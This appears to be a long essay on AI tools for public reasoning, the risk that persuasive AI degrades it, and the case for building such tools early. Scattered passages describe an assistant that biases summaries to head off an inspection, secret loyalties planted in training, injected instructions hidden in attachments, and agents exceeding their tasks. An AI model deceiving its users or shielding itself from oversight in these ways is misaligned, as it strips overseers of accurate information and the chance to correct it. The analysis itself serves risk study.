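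The AI chief of staff in Forethought's concrete projects would combine several of these functions in an agent that manages a person's life and advises them at work and at home. Forethought expects such agents to become widespread within a year or two anyway, so it wants somebody to build the best one early and design it to serve what users want on reflection rather than their momentary impulses. That is a good reason for urgency, but an agent that knows when its user is tired could also use that knowledge to manipulate her. Outsiders might exploit the agent too, for example by hiding instructions to it in a document attached to a memo. When *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) invited ideas from readers, one reader objected that anything on the open web must survive constant hostile input, and that systems run mainly by an AI model are not robust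 enough.

### What is going on and what might happen next

To investigate what the rival laboratory has done, the official could use open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information to work out what people and organisations are doing. With the automated version Forethought describes, she could select a reported action or statement and get a report on likely motives, undisclosed facts, and what she can infer about them. The system keeps a database of hard information and earlier inferences about organisations and people, connects each news story to it, draws new inferences and summarises the important ones. For the memo, it might offer three explanations with evidence for each: the rival has automated its research, it has automated only its experiments, or somebody is exaggerating to attract investors.

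Producing plausible explanations is much easier than knowing which is right. Much of the best evidence is private, and organisations that know they are being monitored this way will choose more carefully what to reveal. Forethought guesses that the tool would still do more good than harm, because so much public information goes unused, but it isn't confident. A first version could cover one field, take expert advice on good practice, and produce about a page of points on each news story. For safety, Forethought recommends using it to check compliance with treaties and sanctions, or whether companies keep their promises, and avoiding work that exposes military weaknesses.

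Next, the official has to consider the consequences of her advice. She could ask an AI forecasting system how likely the rival is to release a much stronger model within six months. She could also use scenario planning on demand to explore what might happen if the government loosened the rules, ordered an inspection or waited. She describes the situation and a possible action, and chooses a few settings. The system identifies the main actors and simulates their decisions, as in a role-playing game, while a "game master" program judges the results. After hundreds of runs, it reports how often each outcome occurred and which events affected it. She can then ask how a different action would have changed the outcomes.

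The same game master judges every run, so hundreds of runs are not hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. If it underestimates how strongly companies react to new rules, the same mistake will affect every run. An outcome that occurs in 70 per cent of runs therefore does not necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of happening. Developers can test the system on historical cases or near-term questions, but Forethought points out that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. For now, the tool is better for finding possibilities the official had missed than for predicting which will happen. Developers could start with a war game that already has rules, which would leave the game master fewer judgements to make.

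After two days she might write that the memo probably exaggerates, that the rival may still have automated a large part of its experiments, and that an independent inspection should come before any rule change. This is better advice than she could have given from the memo alone, but the improvement may be smaller than the number of tools suggests, because their agreement would be weak evidence if the same AI model runs most of them.

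### The high-honesty equilibrium

The tools could help the official even if nobody else used them. But Forethought expects most of their benefit to come from the company's head knowing, before he writes, that people will check what he says.

In a high-honesty equilibrium, most of what people say publicly under their own names is essentially honest, and people disapprove of exceptions and often investigate them. People then generally benefit from being honest, so most information stays reliable. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people lie a lot, nobody is surprised by it, and liars suffer so little that they often benefit from lying. Forethought compares this with corruption, which can also sustain itself at either a high or a low level.

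A calculation shows why both situations can last. Suppose a speaker gains 10 units from a misleading statement and loses 40 if somebody exposes it. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, he expects to lose 4, so the statement is worth making. If checking tools raise the chance to 40 per cent, he expects to lose 16, so it isn't worth making. But where everybody lies, he might lose only 5 if exposed, and then even certain exposure would not deter him. Better detection therefore works best where people still think badly of liars.

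False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If the tools wrongly accuse honest speakers 10 per cent of the time, the expected penalty for honesty is 4, and the expected penalty for lying is only 12 higher, barely more than the gain of 10. At 20 per cent it is only 8 higher, which is less than the gain, so lying is worthwhile again. The tools must therefore reliably distinguish honest statements from misleading ones, which is harder than flagging many misleading ones.

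The people whose opinion matters to a speaker must also see roughly the same verdict. This conflicts with Forethought's suggestion that reliability tracking let users choose the sources they trust on controversial subjects. Users would be more willing to accept the ratings, but a politician could then have a good rating among supporters and a bad one among opponents, much as happens already. It seems better to keep one public rating for claims that people can check against primary sources and mark the rest as disputed.

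Speakers must also have a reputation to lose. An anonymous account can spread a falsehood and disappear, and AI makes such accounts easy to run. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that convincing fakes do damage even if nobody believes them, because people rightly conclude that they can't tell what is true and stop trying. The same reader thinks AI can help more by doing huge amounts of clerical work, such as checking claims and tracing sources, than by having new insights. If so, much depends on whether the effort needed to check claims falls faster than the effort needed to fake them.

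A few attentive users, such as investors, regulators and newspapers, may be enough to change what the head of a company says. Forethought argues that new technology unsettles old habits, which makes this a good time to influence where a society ends up. It gives no example of easier checking moving a whole society from low to high honesty, so such a shift remains a reasonable hope. Smaller shifts, among financial analysts or readers of scientific papers, would be easier to achieve and measure.

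### Four ways to speed up a tool

Commercial developers will build some of these tools without encouragement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in their Forethought article, think outsiders could speed up the most profitable or fashionable applications by only weeks or a few months, but others by many months or even years. They suggest four ways to speed up development.

The first is to supply data and ways of judging performance. For a decision aid such as the guardian angel, somebody could collect examples of serious mistakes people have made. A good test gives developers a target, and where a computer can mark the answers, a model can practise on its own, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. Judging whether a strategic argument is good is much harder to automate. In describing concrete projects, Forethought mentions a collection of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful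 people, and estimates that useful training would need dozens of times more ratings. In its article on automated research, Forethought says people should start collecting human judgements and recording researchers' discussions now, because more AI labour may not speed this work up much.

The second is scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks a task into steps, gives the model tools and checks its work. Rhetoric highlighting mostly needs scaffolding, since existing models can perform most of the steps. A better model may soon make a given piece of scaffolding obsolete, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think scaffolding can still be worth building if it improves a tool at a critical time or produces data for later systems.

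They also want to influence how AI companies and governments allocate computing power, because computing power will increasingly determine how fast each tool improves. This is one reason Finnveden, writing for Forethought, wants teams inside AI companies to work on forecasting and other ambitious reasoning tools. Those teams would already be doing the work if outside projects could no longer compete with the companies' internal models. But the teams would answer to companies with a large stake in the tools' conclusions. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives test the tools publicly, which costs less than building them.

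Finally, people can remove barriers unrelated to AI, for example by designing a clearer interface, building a trusted brand, or preparing an institution to adopt a tool quickly. The official's office may have a model that could write an excellent brief but no secure way to let it read her files. In that case, she would benefit from a privacy system but not from a better model.

The right way to support a tool depends on what is holding it back. Forecasting has clear right answers and probably enough investors already, so Forethought would fund work on data, such as models trained only on text from before a certain date, which researchers can test on later events. For tools that track misinformation, it worries more about people trusting the wrong one, so it prioritizes systems that outsiders can inspect. A model that automates philosophical research might learn to produce arguments that satisfy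 people without being right, so Forethought wants research on training methods before such models are widely used.

### What exists and who pays for it

Most of these tools are only partly built. Forethought reported at the end of 2025 that early technology for assessing rhetoric existed, but not as part of a smooth reading experience, and that there were early prototypes of reliability tracking. AI systems were also writing Community Notes, the reader-approved corrections on the social network X. One reader who replied to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues in February 2026 was building a browser extension to add such notes to any web page. Another pointed out that people had already built web-wide annotation many times, and named Hypothes.is and margin.at. Margin.at had no moderation and did not let users edit or delete their own annotations. A third reader suggested offering the tools as plug-ins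 for AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, so that users would not have to install anything in their browser.

Forecasting and decision analysis tools have more established builders. Finnveden reported in 2024 that FutureSearch, which uses AI for forecasting and other difficult questions, had received money from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy to develop forecasting tests. The forecasting platform Metaculus was running a series for AI forecasters only. Elicit, which grew out of the research organisation Ought, makes an AI research assistant intended to improve human judgement. Squiggle AI, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), automates part of decision analysis. Its maker argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and were probably not selected for brilliance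 at it. If that is right, AI could help them with strategy sooner than their seniority suggests.

The decision aids' main competitors are general chatbots, which many people already use for advice and reflection. Forethought accepts that specialised tools may be no better, in which case it would try to persuade chatbot companies to improve their products for these uses. It expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main early users of OSINT and scenario planning tools, because these may need a lot of computing power and user time.

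Forethought mostly supplies ideas. It was working on two of its eight concrete projects, AI character evaluation and space governance, and its six-month fellowship, with three full-time scholars, was on space governance. It leaves building the chief of staff and reliability tracking to others. Forethought is fairly confident that developers could already make several of these applications very useful with existing models, and thinks a lack of development effort is a bigger obstacle than it was two years earlier. It hopes that AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments will eventually pay for the work, but accepts that they may not yet see it as a priority.

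## The case that persuasive AI will overwhelm public reasoning

Persuasive AI can be developed without philanthropic funding, because companies, political parties and governments already spend heavily on changing people's minds, and many of them will pay for AI that does it better. Some people who accept that AI could improve public reasoning therefore expect it to make public reasoning worse. They think financial and technical incentives both favour AI that convinces people over AI that informs them. By the time careful fact-checking tools are ready, many people may believe whatever their preferred AI system tells them, or may have stopped listening to arguments.

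### Why persuasion might improve faster than accuracy

A campaign that wants to raise money before a referendum could ask an AI system for a thousand versions of an appeal, send each version to a few hundred people and record who gives. By the evening it would know roughly which versions worked best, and the system could write a thousand more like them. Nobody would have to check whether any of the appeals was true. To find the most accurate appeal, the campaign would have to pay experts to judge each version, and they would be slow and would sometimes disagree. Current AI methods benefit a lot from strong feedback, as Finnveden notes, and the donations would provide it within a day.

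In response to *AI for epistemics*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that AI development already follows this pattern. Manipulation, like programming, gives quick feedback, because people respond immediately to flattery and plausible arguments. The commenter thought AI was therefore speeding up manipulation more than philosophy or long-term strategy. Another commenter was more hopeful and expected general reasoning to catch up as models get better at monitoring their own thinking.

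The strongest claim is that AI will become super-persuasive, meaning far more persuasive than the most skilled humans. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed paper, argues that this will happen within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. Finnveden suggests practice as one reason to expect super-persuasion. A popular chatbot can have more conversations in a day than a professional canvasser has in a lifetime, and its developer can train the next model on all of them. Forethought adds that people may spend many hours with AI companions, giving a slightly biased model far more time to influence them than a stranger at the door has.

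None of this proves that super-persuasion is possible. AI can improve with practice only while there is more to learn about persuasion, and listeners can always walk away. Forethought accepts that people are not infinitely suggestible and that contact with the facts, or with other communities, limits how distorted their beliefs can become. But the pessimists' argument doesn't require AI that can convince anyone of anything. If AI makes persuasion somewhat more effective and much cheaper, public opinion will depend more on who can afford the best systems. Rival campaigns with equal budgets might cancel each other out, but a residents' group with no budget could not offset a company's well-funded campaign.

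The people in charge need not intend to deceive anyone either. Forethought gives the example of a company that trains an AI system partly on its own profits, without considering how this might bias what the system tells people. A shopping assistant trained this way could learn to exaggerate the faults of cheap products even though nobody at the company asked it to.

### When anyone can argue for anything

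An impressive argument has usually been some evidence for its conclusion, partly because impressive arguments for false claims were harder to find. Suppose skilled advocates can make an impressive case for 90 per cent of true claims but only 10 per cent of false ones. Someone who starts out thinking a claim 50 per cent likely to be true should raise that to 90 per cent after hearing such a case for it. If AI can make an equally impressive case for 90 per cent of false claims as well, hearing one is no longer evidence, and the listener should stay at 50 per cent.

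The numbers are invented, but they show how the stubbornness that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear could be sensible for each person and still harm everyone. People would have no more reason to believe a scientist's correct warning than any other impressive case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "epistemic learned helplessness" to describe people giving up on finding the truth because checking has become too hard. It adds that people may lose trust in fact-checkers and peer review along with everything else, so checking would become less effective just as it became more necessary.

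An argument remains useful if the listener can check its steps. Whether people can keep up with checking depends on how much effort it takes, and several writers expect them to fall behind. Singh, in *Epistemic Destabilization*, describes an "epistemic inflation" in which claims multiply faster than anyone can verify them. Singh argues that AI now outpaces peer review and expert approval, which used to slow the production of knowledge. AI can also check claims, but this helps only people who trust the AI checker.

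False ideas may also spread faster than corrections. Forethought expects cultural change to speed up as AI systems write and pass on more of what people read, which could give attention-grabbing ideas a growing advantage over true ones. People could also find contagious ideas deliberately, by testing thousands of variants and keeping the ones that get shared. If a false story doubles its audience every hour and a correction takes ten hours, the audience grows about a thousandfold before the correction appears. If AI fact-checkers cut the delay to five hours, the audience would grow only 32-fold. But if the story's promoters found a version that doubled its audience every half-hour, it would still grow a thousandfold in five hours. In practice, growth would slow as the story ran out of new readers, but faster checking achieves little if false stories spread faster to the same degree.

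### Three mechanisms that may amplify one another

Yang and colleagues give the broadest research-based version of the case in their June 2026 paper. They define epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy. They trace these risks to persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. The persuasion risks include deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation, incitement to crime and the escalation of conflicts, and unintended harm to users' mental health.

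People have long offloaded mental work to technology, but Yang and colleagues think AI lets them do so in a qualitatively different way. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) helps explain the difference. People who save their passwords on a computer hand over information, while people who take a belief from an AI system also let that belief guide what they infer and do. For example, an official who accepts a chatbot's view that nobody could enforce a treaty may go on to oppose the treaty and distrust its supporters. In the most serious form, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary offloading because the answer replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

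*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an AI agent reports news that other AI systems then take in and spread. A false report could then appear to have a dozen separate sources. The paper also warns of "monocultures", in which people and machines all come to frame problems and weigh evidence the same way.

Yang and colleagues think feedback loops are already making ideas more uniform and may later fragment them. Both could happen at once if views converged within each group while the groups moved apart. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a scenario in which political groups each defer to their own reasoning AI, which confirms what the group already thinks until its views are fixed. This could happen even if developers had broadly solved the problem of making AI do what people want. Finnveden describes how it could start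 with some people asking their assistants to protect them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and with communities pressing their members to do the same. An assistant that did this well could prevent its user from ever changing their mind.

The mechanisms could also make each other worse. Someone who has lost the habit of forming opinions is easier to manipulate, and successful propaganda can become training text for later models. Yang and colleagues conclude that humanity's ability to handle AI and other risks may depend on how well its institutions can still reason. They think it may be critical to act before that capacity declines, because a government that no longer understands how AI is affecting public debate would struggle to regulate AI.

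*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes more specifically how institutions could lose touch with the public. Generating plausible text takes far less effort than verifying and correcting it. A government that invited comments on a new AI law might therefore receive a hundred thousand thoughtful letters and be unable to tell how many people had sent them. Finnveden describes a slower decline. To some extent, people have needed accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, though he notes that religions with many false beliefs have also done well. Once AI can make all their decisions, people could hold almost any beliefs without losing power.

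Yang and colleagues collect evidence about each mechanism separately. From their analysis, they judge that the mechanisms are likely to amplify one another. The further conclusion that governments would become unable to regulate AI is more speculative.

### From disruption to collapse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the phrase "epistemic disruption", which suggests turbulence that a society can get through. Some people who otherwise accept the paper's picture fear a worse outcome that they call epistemic collapse, in which people would lose their shared standards for deciding what is true.

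People who expect persuasive AI to overwhelm public reasoning argue mainly against the idea that AI tools would prevent it. Community Notes can correct a post on X because people who disagree about politics still mostly agree on what counts as evidence. People learn to trust a forecasting system from its record, but an intelligence explosion would leave little time to build one. Advice about values is useful only to people who can distinguish it from manipulation. The tools would fail if people no longer shared standards of evidence. Some people would then believe every announcement from an AI system, others would reject them all, and many would go back and forth.

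To explain why the standards would fail, proponents of this argument usually point to the speed of discovery. Researchers might overturn basic beliefs, such as those about consciousness, faster than people could absorb the changes, at a time when people were also anxious about their jobs and safety. But basic beliefs matter less to public reasoning than this suggests. Philosophers already disagree about consciousness, and hardly anybody uses a theory of truth to decide whether a minister lied. People also defer to experts on most things they haven't checked themselves, including whether the Earth goes round the Sun. It isn't clear why they would refuse to listen to a forecaster with an excellent record just because the world had become strange.

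People also tend to be right about things that affect their daily lives. A driver who is wrong about which side of the road to use finds out quickly, while somebody who is wrong about the age of the Earth can live well anyway. This is much less reassuring for the decisions that matter most in an intelligence explosion. People may never find out if they are wrong about whether digital beings can suffer, and if they underestimate the chance that AI will escape control, they may find out too late.

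A collapse of all shared standards therefore seems unlikely, but lasting confusion about these particular questions is quite possible. The argument also gives one reason to build tools early. If a forecasting system needs years to earn trust, it should start building its track record before an intelligence explosion begins.

### An adviser that is usually right

The official who received the company head's memo would be on guard against his arguments, but less so against her own AI assistant. The assistant might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or somebody might have tampered with its training to give it a secret loyalty. Even without such aims, it could be epistemically misaligned, meaning it steers its users away from the truth in ways nobody detects.

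Suppose an AI assistant has given a manager a year of excellent help with budgets, drafts and meetings, so she has good reason to rely on it. Then a colleague starts urging an inspection that would expose the assistant's real aims. The assistant summarises his reports a little unfairly, puts them near the bottom of her reading list and gives her a weak argument when she asks for the best case on his side. It never argues against him openly. Her doubts about him grow, and staff in other departments seem to share them because they use the same system. The assistant only has to convince her that her colleague exaggerates, not that something obviously false is true.

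Checking some of the assistant's work might not help much. Suppose it gives her a thousand pieces of advice in a year, of which twenty contain honest mistakes and three are deliberate deceptions. If she checks fifty at random, she has about a one in seven chance of examining any of the three. She would also expect to find about one honest mistake, so she might mistake a deception for another. And if the assistant chooses carefully when to deceive her, it will do so on questions she can't easily check. More checking would improve her chances, but it would slow her down, and colleagues who simply trusted their assistants would get more done.

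Some mistakes already get through because people do not check. When British police banned Israeli fans from a football match, they cited an earlier game involving the fans' team, which an AI system had made up. The error was unintentional, and critics could expose it by looking up the fixture. Claims about a colleague's judgement or a rival's intentions are harder to check.

Some critics take the danger seriously but think persuasion is the wrong name for it. They argue that an official defers to an AI assistant because the assistant is useful and competent. Human experts also sometimes mislead politicians, since many exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived this. On this view, the main task is to make AI advisers trustworthy enough to defer to once humans can no longer follow events. AI developers will also probably control what their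 systems may claim on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is conscious.

The critics seem right about what needs fixing, but the comparison with human experts is only partly reassuring. A politician's human advisers have different teachers and employers, and none of them summarises everything the politician reads. One AI model can summarise everything that thousands of officials read, with the same bias each time. Forethought makes a similar point about deliberate interference, arguing that influencing many AI systems at once could be much easier than influencing many people. Letting developers control what their systems may claim would help against an AI with aims of its own, but it would also give those companies influence over every official who used their products.

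A second adviser from a different developer would be a safeguard only if it detected the deception, had a chance to report it, and neither shared the first adviser's fault nor cooperated with it. The official would also have to judge between two systems with more knowledge than she has. Structured debates between AI systems might help her, but an office short of time might not hold them.

### Whether people want what persuaders supply

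Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already contained far more falsehood than anyone could read, yet most people saw little of it. Those who read a lot of it had mostly gone looking for it, often because it suited their existing views. They therefore expected little to change if falsehoods became easier to produce or more polished, since people's attention is already full and crude fakes already satisfy those who want them. They also doubted that using AI to tailor messages to each reader would make them much more persuasive.

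People's limited reading time is a strong answer to the fear of a flood of fake articles. If AI multiplies the number of false stories by a hundred, people won't have a hundred times as many hours to read them. This limit also weakens the concern about false stories spreading faster than corrections, because even a contagious idea has to compete with everything else for readers.

The best reply is that AI assistants can influence people who aren't looking for misinformation. People open them for help with work, homework or a difficult letter, and influence can come along with the help. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the features that make chatbots useful may bypass the mental habits humans evolved for judging what others tell them. It draws on a theory of "epistemic vigilance" by the anthropologist Dan Sperber and colleagues, including Mercier himself. For example, a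 patient and fluent explanation from a human usually indicates some knowledge and some goodwill, because explaining things well takes effort. A chatbot can be patient and fluent about anything with almost no effort.

This remains a hypothesis, and people may learn to judge chatbots by other signs, as they learned to distrust scam emails. Still, the reply changes which part of the pessimists' case looks strongest. Anonymous fake news is a weaker threat than they sometimes suggest, while a trusted assistant is a more serious one. A campaign to mislead a minister and three advisers would not need a large audience. The demand objection also doesn't cover cognitive offloading or the narrowing of ideas, since both can happen when everything people read is accurate. Demand may itself be part of the problem if people prefer assistants that agree with them.

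### Rules for AI communication

Pessimists often propose laws as well as better tools. Finnveden's first target is real-time AI content that political campaigns pay for. A law could require such a system to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same position with every user. Without the second rule, a campaign's chatbot could promise higher farm subsidies to a farmer and lower food taxes to a shopper, and deny to each that it had promised the other anything. Finnveden thinks it would plausibly be good if these rules made it hard to build an engaging campaign chatbot.

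He also proposes telling people when they are talking to an AI. California already had some disclosure rules when he wrote, and developers could add watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-made content. The ban on paid favourable treatment, which he would also consider, addresses hidden advertising. Readers can usually recognise an advertisement beside a news article, but they can't see that a hotel chain has paid for a friendly recommendation in the middle of a conversation.

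Governments could test such laws before passing them. Researchers could ask one group of AI systems to instil false beliefs in volunteers while following a proposed rule, and another group to do so without it. They could then measure how much the rule reduced the deception and how much less useful it made the systems for honest purposes. Finnveden also suggests using an idea from the researcher Tom Davidson to train AI systems to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. But he warns that defending against manipulation may be harder than manipulating.

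Each rule leaves large gaps. Listeners who see that a speaker is labelled as an AI still don't know whether to believe it, and labels on everything could add to the general distrust that pessimists fear. A ban on outside payments would not stop a developer from making its chatbot favour the developer's own interests. A consistent system could still tell everybody the same falsehood. The official's misaligned assistant could obey all these rules, since she knows it is an AI, nobody has paid for its advice, and it can cite real reports selectively.

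Laws about what AI may tell people can also become political tools. In a 2024 Forethought article on such laws, Finnveden wants countries to avoid bad ones as well as adopt good ones. He is wary of a ban on blatant falsehoods, but other rules carry the risk too, and it grows with the number of judgements an enforcer has to make. An enforcer can fairly easily check whether a chatbot identified itself as an AI. It is harder to judge whether the chatbot cited an adequate source, and a government could accept its own statistics while rejecting the opposition's research. A consistency rule could also be abused. It looks more neutral because a regulator can ask a system the same question a thousand times while posing as users with different politics, but the regulator still chooses the questions, decides which differences count as contradictions, and could examine only the systems that its critics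 use. Letting opposition parties write some of the test questions and publishing all the results would make this abuse harder, though only where the government still tolerates an opposition.

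## The case against a special effort to build these tools now

Someone can accept that AI may badly damage public reasoning, and that laws will only partly prevent it, yet doubt that a few hundred people should start building reasoning tools now. Companies may build the tools anyway. Better models may replace whatever the few hundred people produce, or AI may soon do the same work for almost nothing. And if the problem is that events will move too fast for people to think, slowing events down might be simpler.

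### What companies will build anyway

Companies already have good reasons to sell AI that reasons well. Investors pay for accurate forecasts, and law firms want citations to cases that exist. A model that can analyse contracts can probably also analyse treaties, so the public gets better tools as a by-product of commercial work with far more funding than any charity has. A charity's contribution might even make no difference. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which accompanies the article by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, explains that when a philanthropist pays for a tool that a company was about to build, the company may spend its money on something else, and the tool ends up about as good as it would have been.

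However, the appendices suggest that a market might need a year or two to adjust, and in an intelligence explosion, many of the decisions the tools are for could come during that time. Markets also serve whoever pays. Even if users reward honest models, which is uncertain, few public figures would buy a system that exposes their broken promises. Millions of voters would benefit from it, but each would benefit too little to pay much.

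Finnveden's Forethought article notes that few organisations routinely forecast important questions by assigning probabilities and keeping score. He guesses that the practice helps, but not enough for newcomers who use it to beat experienced professionals who don't, and that professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, partly because AI developers already measure performance in numbers. The slow spread of forecasting therefore shows that markets can neglect a good method for years, but it is weaker evidence that they will neglect AI forecasting.

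The market argument rules out a lot of work. Finnveden would leave industry to train models on text written by other models, build agents that can work for longer, and teach them to use software designed for humans. All three would improve reasoning tools a great deal, but companies have huge incentives to pursue them. Outsiders can do more by building tools that have no obvious customer, or by showing companies that a neglected tool works.

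### Whether better models will replace them

In AI research, methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. Researchers call this the bitter lesson because it has made a lot of careful work obsolete. For example, deep learning, which learns from very large numbers of examples, replaced automated translation tools that engineers had spent years building.

Something similar could happen to a reasoning tool. Suppose a team spends a year on a forecasting program that looks up how often similar events have happened, lists reasons for and against, and combines them with a formula. The next general model might do all this without instructions and skip unnecessary steps. The team's users would then switch to the general model, and the year's work would be of little use. Finnveden largely agrees. He expects many short-term improvements to stop mattering within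 a couple of years and doubts that future forecasting systems will follow fixed steps.

He therefore proposes two tests for durable work. A project should become more useful as computing power grows, and industry should not already have strong reasons to do it. One of his favourite projects is a system in which some AI models write questions about tomorrow's news, others forecast the answers, and others mark the forecasts against the next day's paper. With more computing power, the system produces more questions for models to learn from. He also suggests training models on text in the order people wrote it, so that researchers can stop training at any date and test forecasts of what came next. Somebody has to try this on small models first, because a developer must choose the order before an expensive training run starts and won't risk weakening the model with an untested one.

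Few projects pass both tests easily, because the tests tend to conflict. More computation helps most in areas where a computer can check the answers, but companies also like to invest in those areas. By 2026, for example, Forethought believed that forecasting probably had enough investors. Companies are less interested in areas where answers can't be checked automatically, but progress there depends more on human judgement, and the bitter lesson is a reason not to rely on that.

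Experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth may come closest. Their results are partly about human listeners, who change much less from year to year than AI models do. Finnveden adds that some of these experiments need to start early. A study of how people forecast with AI help has to wait for real events to happen, because researchers can leave last year's events out of a model's training but can't hide them from volunteers. Even these results could become outdated if later models find new ways to mislead people.

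Finnveden also sees some value in work that doesn't last. The people who do it learn skills they can apply to the next model, and an impressive demonstration might persuade an AI company or a government to invest. But he is only somewhat convinced, because leaders may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is, regardless of how it does on a forecasting test. The appendices recommend aiming for improvements that help soon, while the models in use are still similar, and preferring good datasets to software written around one model.

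### When AI can do the building

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If this continues, a fact-checking system that would take five engineers two years today might take AI engineers a weekend, so building it now would take far more work than building it later. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people want, might then design far better tools than anyone has thought of. In their Forethought article, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept part of this argument, agreeing that people can spend their time on something else where they can realistically wait and have the work done later with little effort.

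Some decisions may come before such help is available, and waiting has other drawbacks too. Forethought's 2026 article on automated research identifies three things that could still hold the tools back once AI does most of the development: computing power, adoption and trust, and ground truth (a reliable way to tell whether an answer is good).

Automated development may need a lot of computing power to run the AI researchers, do their experiments and train specialised models. Money would then matter more than expertise. Today, a good system for tracking misinformation requires editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Propagandists can buy computing power as easily as newspapers can, so automation could remove that advantage. This is a reason to start building such systems early, but for most other tools the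 need for computing power is mainly a reason to persuade companies, funders and governments to set some aside.

Even if AI can write the software quickly, people may take years to adopt and trust it. People tend to trust widely used tools and to use tools they trust, so a mediocre early product could keep its position after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself. Forethought calls this trust lock-in, and points out that some tool will be first in any case. If builders who worry about lock-in wait until their tools are excellent, somebody less careful will probably get the advantage.

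Ground truth is the hardest of the three to supply. A computer can test a program, but it can't determine whether a philosophical argument is sound or merely satisfying. A general model's judgement can be enough to make a tool fairly useful, but to make it excellent, developers need some way to recognise excellent answers.

Developers could ask human experts, but as AI automates the engineering, the experts become a much larger share of the cost. Suppose a project spends $900,000 on engineering and $100,000 on expert judges. If AI cuts the engineering bill to $9,000, the judges' share rises from a tenth to more than nine-tenths. Developers would be tempted to use AI judges instead, and would then have to find out whether each generation of judges corrects the last one's errors or adds to them. Forethought has no clear picture of the solution. It recommends studying how current tools fail,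 and thinks models might learn a lot from a good practice method before they are capable of inventing one.

An aligned superintelligence would presumably solve more of these problems, but people would still have to choose to listen to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that officials often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology even when impartial experts are available, and they could choose AI advisers the same way. The argument for waiting is therefore a good reason to delay most of the programming, but a much weaker reason to delay collecting human judgements, testing tools and earning trust.

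### What three months could change

Whether a small speed-up would put a protective tool ahead of the danger it addresses, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope, depends partly on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months. A tool that arrives three months early would then be, on any given date, about 1.7 times as capable as it would otherwise have been (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68). If capability doubled every seven months, the factor would be only about 1.35.

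Now suppose that a highly persuasive AI system will appear in month 12, and that a tool for checking its claims would appear in month 14. A three-month speed-up brings the tool forward to month 11, so people can check the system's claims from its first day. In other situations the same speed-up leaves the order unchanged:

| Situation | Tool without extra work | Tool with extra work | Persuasive system | Which comes first? |
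|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | Month 14 | Month 11 | Month 12 | The tool, because of the extra work |
| Tool far behind | Month 20 | Month 17 | Month 12 | The persuasive system either way |
| Tool already ahead | Month 10 | Month 7 | Month 12 | The tool either way |
| A company would have built it anyway | Month 11 | Month 11 | Month 12 | The tool either way |
| Users need six months to adopt it | In use by month 20 | In use by month 17 | Month 12 | The persuasive system either way |
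| The work also speeds up persuasion by three months | Month 14 | Month 11 | Month 9 | The persuasive system either way |

If the persuasive system arrives at month 12 either way, the speed-up changes which comes first only if the tool would otherwise have arrived between months 12 and 15. If the tool were equally likely to arrive at any time in a two-year period, there would be a one in eight chance of that. Those odds are reasonable for a cheap project with a lot at stake but poor for a whole field's main strategy, unless people can tell when the two arrival dates will be close.

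A checking tool that comes second can still help. In the case where it is far behind, the extra work cuts the time without one from eight months to five. That reduces any damage that builds up gradually, but it would not help with an irreversible vote in month 13. The adoption case also suggests putting effort into preparing users in advance, which could save more time than finishing the software sooner.

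### Slowing AI instead

If human reasoning can't keep up with a century of change in a decade, the direct solution is to slow AI so that the change is spread over more years. In the compressed century, President Kennedy would probably have benefited more from extra time than from a better briefing. Slowing AI would likewise help everyone who has to make decisions, without requiring them to trust a new system. Courts and elections could keep to their usual schedules, and researchers could study one generation of models before the next appeared. Some people would go further and prohibit general-purpose AI that is smarter than humans.

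One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own proposals is to slow the intelligence explosion. A country or alliance with a large lead could slow down at the most dangerous time, and governments could require safety tests before companies release new models. They warn that such rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise the rules could favour countries that ignored them.

In 2026 the idea gained support from the companies building the most advanced AI. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even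 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

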